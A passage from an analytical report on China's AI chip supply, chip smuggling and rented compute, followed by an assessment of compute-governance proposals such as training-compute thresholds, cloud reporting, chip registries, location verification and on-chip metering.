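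SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the 950 on a process called N+3, which fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC seems to have enough capacity for now. If 35% of dies work, each wafer would supply about 50 good ones, and the year's 950s would take around 3,600 wafers a month. Even at a 10% yield, they would take only 12,500. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, although some of it is needed for phone chips and other companies' AI chips.

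Memory is the tighter limit. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was expected to produce only limited amounts of HBM3E in 2026, with yields of 20 to 30% against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware. In tests, its chips performed more like the older HBM3. Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026) cites a more optimistic Morgan Stanley note, according to which CXMT began mass production in November at a yield of about 40%. But in the same note, Morgan Stanley lowered its forecast for all Chinese AI chips to 4.6 million in 2027 and 6.6 million in 2028.

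Epoch AI expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, still roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, or 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth. The shortage of HBM would ease, but Nvidia's chips would do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026.

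Huawei's roadmap emphasizes memory over arithmetic. According to figures in Inc. Russia, the Ascend 980, due in 2029, should have 38.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 75% more than Nvidia's Rubin, but only 41% of Rubin's 8-bit speed. Rubin will be three years old by then. Huawei also plans to stack one logic die on top of another to fit more transistors into the same area. A phone chip already uses this method, but the first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack dies made on a much denser process.

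### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one that starts from indictments and press investigations into chips leaving legal supply chains, and another that multiplies the number of sellers inside China by each one's likely sales. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes reporters and investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the total.

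Two cases make up most of the reported total of about 280,000, and neither has led to a finding in court. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through another company. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million of it reached China, but not that the rest did. A plea deal provides firmer evidence in the Hao Global case, but that case involves only 1,776 GPUs.

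The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. These figures don't show where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal exports. HeadTopics' *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO After Affair Raises Security Concerns* reports that Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to count its chips and that Singapore is investigating.

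The case drew far more attention when Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* recounts an earlier New York Times report that he had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive and that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. Beijing denies this. Huang apologised for being unfaithful to his wife but did not name anyone, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that its secrets or national security had suffered. Nvidia's inquiry is still open, and the resignation is not evidence about where Megaspeed's GPUs went.

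### Renting compute abroad

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that the share had already reached 36%. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, writes that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could already be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%, which would make rented chips more than a third of the new total. Cloud companies could resolve the uncertainty, but the four largest American ones would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

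Chinese companies have been willing to pay extra for rented chips. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, looked for groups of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs in Europe in 2026, mainly to serve users. Under one proposal, it would have paid 30 to 50% more up front than a customer from elsewhere because operators feared a ban, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). None of the report's sources said a deal had followed.

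Distance from the developers does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using these foreign chips for large training runs, because the chips in a run exchange data mostly within one site. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible, citing the delay in sending data over such distances. US restrictions are now a more serious obstacle, since the November rule requires licences for much of this rental business. Some analysts had argued for leaving rental open. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), rental lets Washington see what Chinese companies are doing and gives it leverage it can use later.

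### Which chips trained China's models

A Chinese model that performs well shows little about Chinese chips unless its developer trained it on them. Public evidence about which chips were used to train the best-known models is uneven.

| Model | Training chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia H800 | DeepSeek's own account |
| DeepSeek R2 | Nvidia, after a failed attempt on Ascend | Epoch AI |
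| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Nvidia GB300s in Thailand | White House allegation |
| DeepSeek V5 | Ascend 950 | Plan for 2027 |

Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train R2 on Ascend, but they couldn't complete a single training run. DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, runs well on Ascend because the two companies prepared for it together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). V4's performance is evidence that Ascend is good for running models, but not that it is good for training them. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell GPUs.

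*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who said that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers in China, and that Moonshot disputes the documents.

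None of these cases shows a leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips. If DeepSeek trains V5 on the Ascend 950 as planned, that will be a much better test of whether Chinese chips can train one.

### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

The Chinese government also keeps Nvidia's chips out. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025. It has since blocked the H200 at the border to protect domestic chip makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* says that officials have told companies to buy Chinese chips, but also blames American conditions on how buyers use the H200.

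China is giving up a lot of compute this way. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that the US rule of January 2026 could allow the sale of up to a million chips to China, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Even using Epoch AI's higher estimate for Huawei, a million H200s would have more computing power than the company's 2026 output.

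Beijing apparently accepts less compute now in return for a domestic industry that Washington can't cut off. Its policy also guarantees customers for Huawei, so rising Ascend sales don't prove that companies would choose the chip over an H200.

### Have the controls worked?

Huawei's sales are the best evidence that controls sped up the Chinese chip industry. The company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) finds that China, helped by subsidies, accelerated its efforts to make advanced chips after US restrictions began in 2019. Controls also gave Chinese labs a reason to adapt their models to Huawei's Ascend chips and to use less compute. Chan testified to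 a House committee that limited access to compute is one reason China focuses on efficient models.

The evidence that controls slowed China is stronger, because it concerns total compute and not only where the chips come from. Huawei's best chip has half the arithmetic speed of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The supply of HBM, which US rules restrict directly, limits how many chips Huawei can make, and much of its recent output used parts that will be hard to replace. Chinese labs have kept looking for Nvidia chips despite higher prices and legal risks, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips met their needs.

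US export controls have both pushed customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia to Huawei and left those customers with fewer and weaker chips. Huawei's output is growing quickly, but from such a small base that it is not catching up with Nvidia's. It is harder to say how much of the shortage US controls caused, because since 2025 the Chinese government has turned away chips that US rules would have allowed.

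## Proposals for governing compute, tested against a mixed stock of chips

Export controls restrict who may receive AI chips. Compute governance is the broader idea that governments could use control over chips, or information about them, to regulate what people do with AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known argument for it when Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Accelerators that companies design for themselves now make up a large part of the world's compute, so some of the argument needs rechecking.

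### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or trained models, which anyone can copy. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, in chips or operations per second. Its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies.

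Detecting a data centre depends more on the building than on the type of chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. At that scale, the cooling equipment looks out of proportion to the building. At 1 megawatt, the coolers look like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The estimate rests on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

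Because that limit is in megawatts, newer, more efficient chips let an owner hide more compute below it, whether they are GPUs or specialized accelerators. Google's 9,216-chip Ironwood system needs nearly 10 megawatts and provides as much compute as about 21,500 H100s. Rubin GPUs drawing the same total power, at the 3.2 kilowatts each that Nvidia reported in a benchmark, would match about 28,000 H100s.

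Excludability changes more, because a company that designs its own chips doesn't depend on a seller such as Nvidia, which can refuse a customer. To deny that company chips, a government has to act through the foundry, the packager or the memory makers, as the US foundry rule does. There are still few of these suppliers, so manufacturing remains concentrated even though more companies now design chips.

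A mixed stock of chips reduces quantifiability most. The number of chips is a poor measure of compute when one Ironwood does the work of 2.3 H100s. Operations per second is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the number format and doesn't account for memory.

### Training-compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. This rule is in force. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary agreements.

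California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier models. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have moved their rules into federal law (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A revised outline from November would instead set a federal minimum and mostly let states keep laws that are as strict or stricter (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A draft from June 2026 applied its strictest duties to developers that had both the most powerful models and more than $500 million in annual revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The revenue test does not depend on which chips a developer uses.

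A threshold in operations also suits custom chips, because it applies to the model regardless of who made the chips or whether they were sold. But the number of operations is hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. When a developer rents GPUs, its figure can at least be compared with the cloud provider's bill, but Google has no outside provider's bill to compare when it trains a model on its own TPUs.

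The EU threshold, the revoked US order and the British code all ignore inference, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, so chips that only run finished models fall outside them. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might in this way match one trained with 10²⁶.

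The distinction between training and inference chips is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has generated, so an inference chip can do much of the work of training. A developer that doesn't count the operations run on inference chips will report a smaller total for training compute.

### One training run, counted three ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with exactly 10²⁵ operations. The number of chip-hours is

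$$\text{chip-hours}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}$$

The table assumes that every chip reaches 30% of its peak, the figure Sastry and colleagues use for the H100. The electricity figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts for an H100 and about 1 kilowatt for an Ironwood.

| Chip and number format | Operations | Chip-hours (million) | Electricity (megawatt-hours) |
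|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 10²⁵ | 9.4 | 6,600 |
| H100, 8-bit | 10²⁵ | 4.7 | 3,300 |
| Ironwood, 16-bit | 10²⁵ | 4.0 | 4,000 |
| Ironwood, 8-bit | 10²⁵ | 2.0 | 2,000 |

Only the number of operations stays the same when the hardware changes, and it is also the only figure an outsider can't read off a bill or an electricity meter. An inspector who saw 4.0 million chip-hours and wrongly assumed 16-bit work on H100s would calculate 4.3×10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold. Making the same mistake with the 4,000 megawatt-hours would give 6.1×10²⁴. The electricity estimate is closer here because the two chips differ less in efficiency than in speed, but both estimates would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

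Utilisation adds further error. In tests by Ding and colleagues, one training program ran 3.4 times as fast as another on the same sixteen A100s. The placement of the meter also matters, because including the rest of the server would double the H100's electricity use to about 13,200 megawatt-hours.

The same problem affects whole fleets. OpenAI's compute grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Each megawatt therefore provided roughly 1.8 times as much compute at the end as at the start. To check a limit set in operations, a regulator also needs to know the chip, the number format and the utilisation.

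### Reporting by cloud providers

Cloud providers already keep billing records of which chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. A government could require them to report very large jobs and to verify who is paying, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Ansari rates the billing records as usable today. Identity checks need more work, because a customer can split a job among several providers.

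Executive Order 14110 included both kinds of duty, and no general American requirement has replaced it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires some customer checks, but only for data centres abroad.

A mixed stock complicates rules like the order's definition of a large cluster, which set the limit at 10²⁰ operations per second. About 50,500 H100s or 21,700 Ironwoods would reach that limit at 8-bit speeds, and twice as many of either at 16-bit speeds. A new rule would have to name the format or use a measure like TPP, which adjusts for it.

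Another part of the order suited custom chips better because it required reports from companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. That requirement would cover Google's training of its own models, which a duty to report customers would miss because there is no customer.

Software can also help show what a cluster is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested how well they work when a customer disguises the job. One proposed signal, the share of instructions that are multiply-accumulates, can separate AI from other work on a GPU but would reveal little on a TPU, which runs mostly neural networks.

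Inference is harder to supervise through customer checks because it consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 proposed controls on inference build on techniques that commercial providers already use, but none is adequate against a state that runs the chips itself.

### Chip registries

A registry would record each AI chip and each change of owner, so that inspectors know where each chip should be. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report transfers, and each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to forge. No such registry exists. The closest American equivalents are the monthly export reports that BIS now requires for some destinations and the inventory logs that data centres must keep if BIS has approved them as "validated end users".

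*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS build a chip registry and use it for spot checks. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office. This would disrupt a large GPU fleet very little, since operators already replace some GPUs each year (about 0.45% in one study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs). If the stock included many chip designs, though, embassy staff would have to recognise a genuine example of each. A Cerebras machine has only one processor, so its owner would lose the use of the whole machine during the check.

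Captive chips, which a company designs and keeps for itself, make a registry both easier and harder to run. They don't pass through the distributors and resellers where most smuggling starts, and their owners are a few well-known companies with very large data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI will be much harder for governments to restrain if chips spread among many small owners. It recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. Google and Amazon adopted much the same arrangement for commercial reasons.

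Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. The method relies heavily on what sellers disclose. Captive chips, which their designers use but don't sell, leave no sales record, so they are hard to count even though they are easy to assign to their designers. Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 stock, for example, was much too high.

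A registry that starts at the foundry would avoid this gap, because TSMC knows how many wafers it has made for Google or Broadcom even if the finished chips are never sold. Koopmanschap and Barten's preferred system tracks chips from fabrication onwards for a similar reason. Their system would need the cooperation of Taiwan, and of China for chips made by SMIC.

Even a complete record of new chips would miss older ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers are learning to train one model on several types of chip at once. Someone could add old, unregistered GPUs to a registered cluster and exceed a compute threshold without the regulator noticing.

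### Location verification

Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

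Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method gives inspectors no information while a chip is in a warehouse or in transit. An owner can also hide a chip's position by sending its replies by a longer route. Ordinary internet routes are slower than the physical limit, so the server has to allow for some extra delay, and a smuggler with a fast private line could use that allowance to make a distant chip seem close.

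Researchers have shown a basic version working on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own, starting with its Blackwell chips. But many chips already in use lack suitable firmware, and makers can't add the feature to them.

Legislation to require location verification on chips is close. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require it on covered chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion. Semiconductor companies have opposed the bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

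Kasanmascheff reports that support in Congress grew after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, although the company reinstated him on 23 November. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still has to pass that package.

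Under this text, whether a chip needs a location check depends on where it goes, not on whether anyone sells it. A TPU that stays in Google's Oklahoma data centre would not need one, but the same chip would if Google shipped it to one of its own data centres in Europe, provided the bill covers that model.

Who does the checking would matter more. Nvidia's system uses servers that Nvidia runs, so the company that checks a chip is usually not the one that owns it. Google would be checking its own captive chips. A regulator would have to run its own servers or audit Google's, and do the same for Amazon, Microsoft and every other designer.

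### Meters and switches inside the chip

A chip could also count its own operations, which bills and electricity meters can't measure. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the firmware could tamper with them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which stops working when a licence runs out. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another proposal would use a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.

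Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research, citing an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips. Each designer would have to build a version for its own hardware, and the versions might count operations differently. On the first TPU, for example, a meter that multiplied active cycles by the number of cells would have counted about twice as many operations as the CNN1 network needed, because half the cells held no useful weight. Regulators would have to define what counts as an operation on each design before they could add up the readings.

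Sastry and colleagues also discuss stronger controls, such as limits on how many chips can exchange data at full speed, licences that a regulator could let expire remotely, and training runs that start only if several parties approve. They describe these as speculative and warn that attackers could take over a remote switch. Limits on links between chips would mainly restrict training and do little to restrict inference with models small enough to run on a few chips.

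### Do efficiency gains defeat any threshold?

Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari discusses, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to support a compute threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations each year, and better chips make each operation cheaper. Small specialised models can also be powerful. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

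Sastry and colleagues accept that a given capability becomes harder to control over time, but argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so a regulator that reviews its thresholds every year can keep monitoring them. Other defenders of thresholds treat them as a first filter for choosing which models to test.

That reply works if the aim is to supervise whichever models are most advanced, but not if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ because training runs have grown, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten write that a threshold meant to cover a fixed danger has to fall. One treaty proposal in their survey would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which together have about the same 8-bit speed as two Rubin GPUs. No satellite could find a cluster that small,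 so such a treaty would depend almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory.

### Surveillance and entrenched incumbents

Other critics worry about the power these tools would give governments. Records of who computes what could expose private activity and trade secrets, and an oppressive government could use a remote switch as easily as a careful one could. To address these concerns, Sastry and colleagues propose limiting the rules to industrial-scale AI computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so a registry of them would not cover ordinary computers.

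This is a good answer for chip registries and for reports on large training runs. It is weaker for inference, because millions of people use the same chips through chatbots. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy, while monitoring a training run does not. If computing shifts from training to inference and regulation follows, the privacy objection will be harder to answer.

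Rules can also protect the large companies they are meant to restrain, because those companies can more easily afford compliance staff. Sastry and colleagues warn that they may also try to influence the regulator, but reply that only large companies would face the rules, because renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million in 2024, far more than a university laboratory or a typical start-up could afford.

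High thresholds spare small companies the paperwork but leave them just as dependent on the owners of chips. *The Closing Window* recommends steering small buyers towards the cloud. That would make compute easier to track because more of it would stay with the hyperscalers, but they already own most of it and sell AI models that compete with their customers' own. A government that did this would need rules on fair access to rented chips as well as on reporting them.
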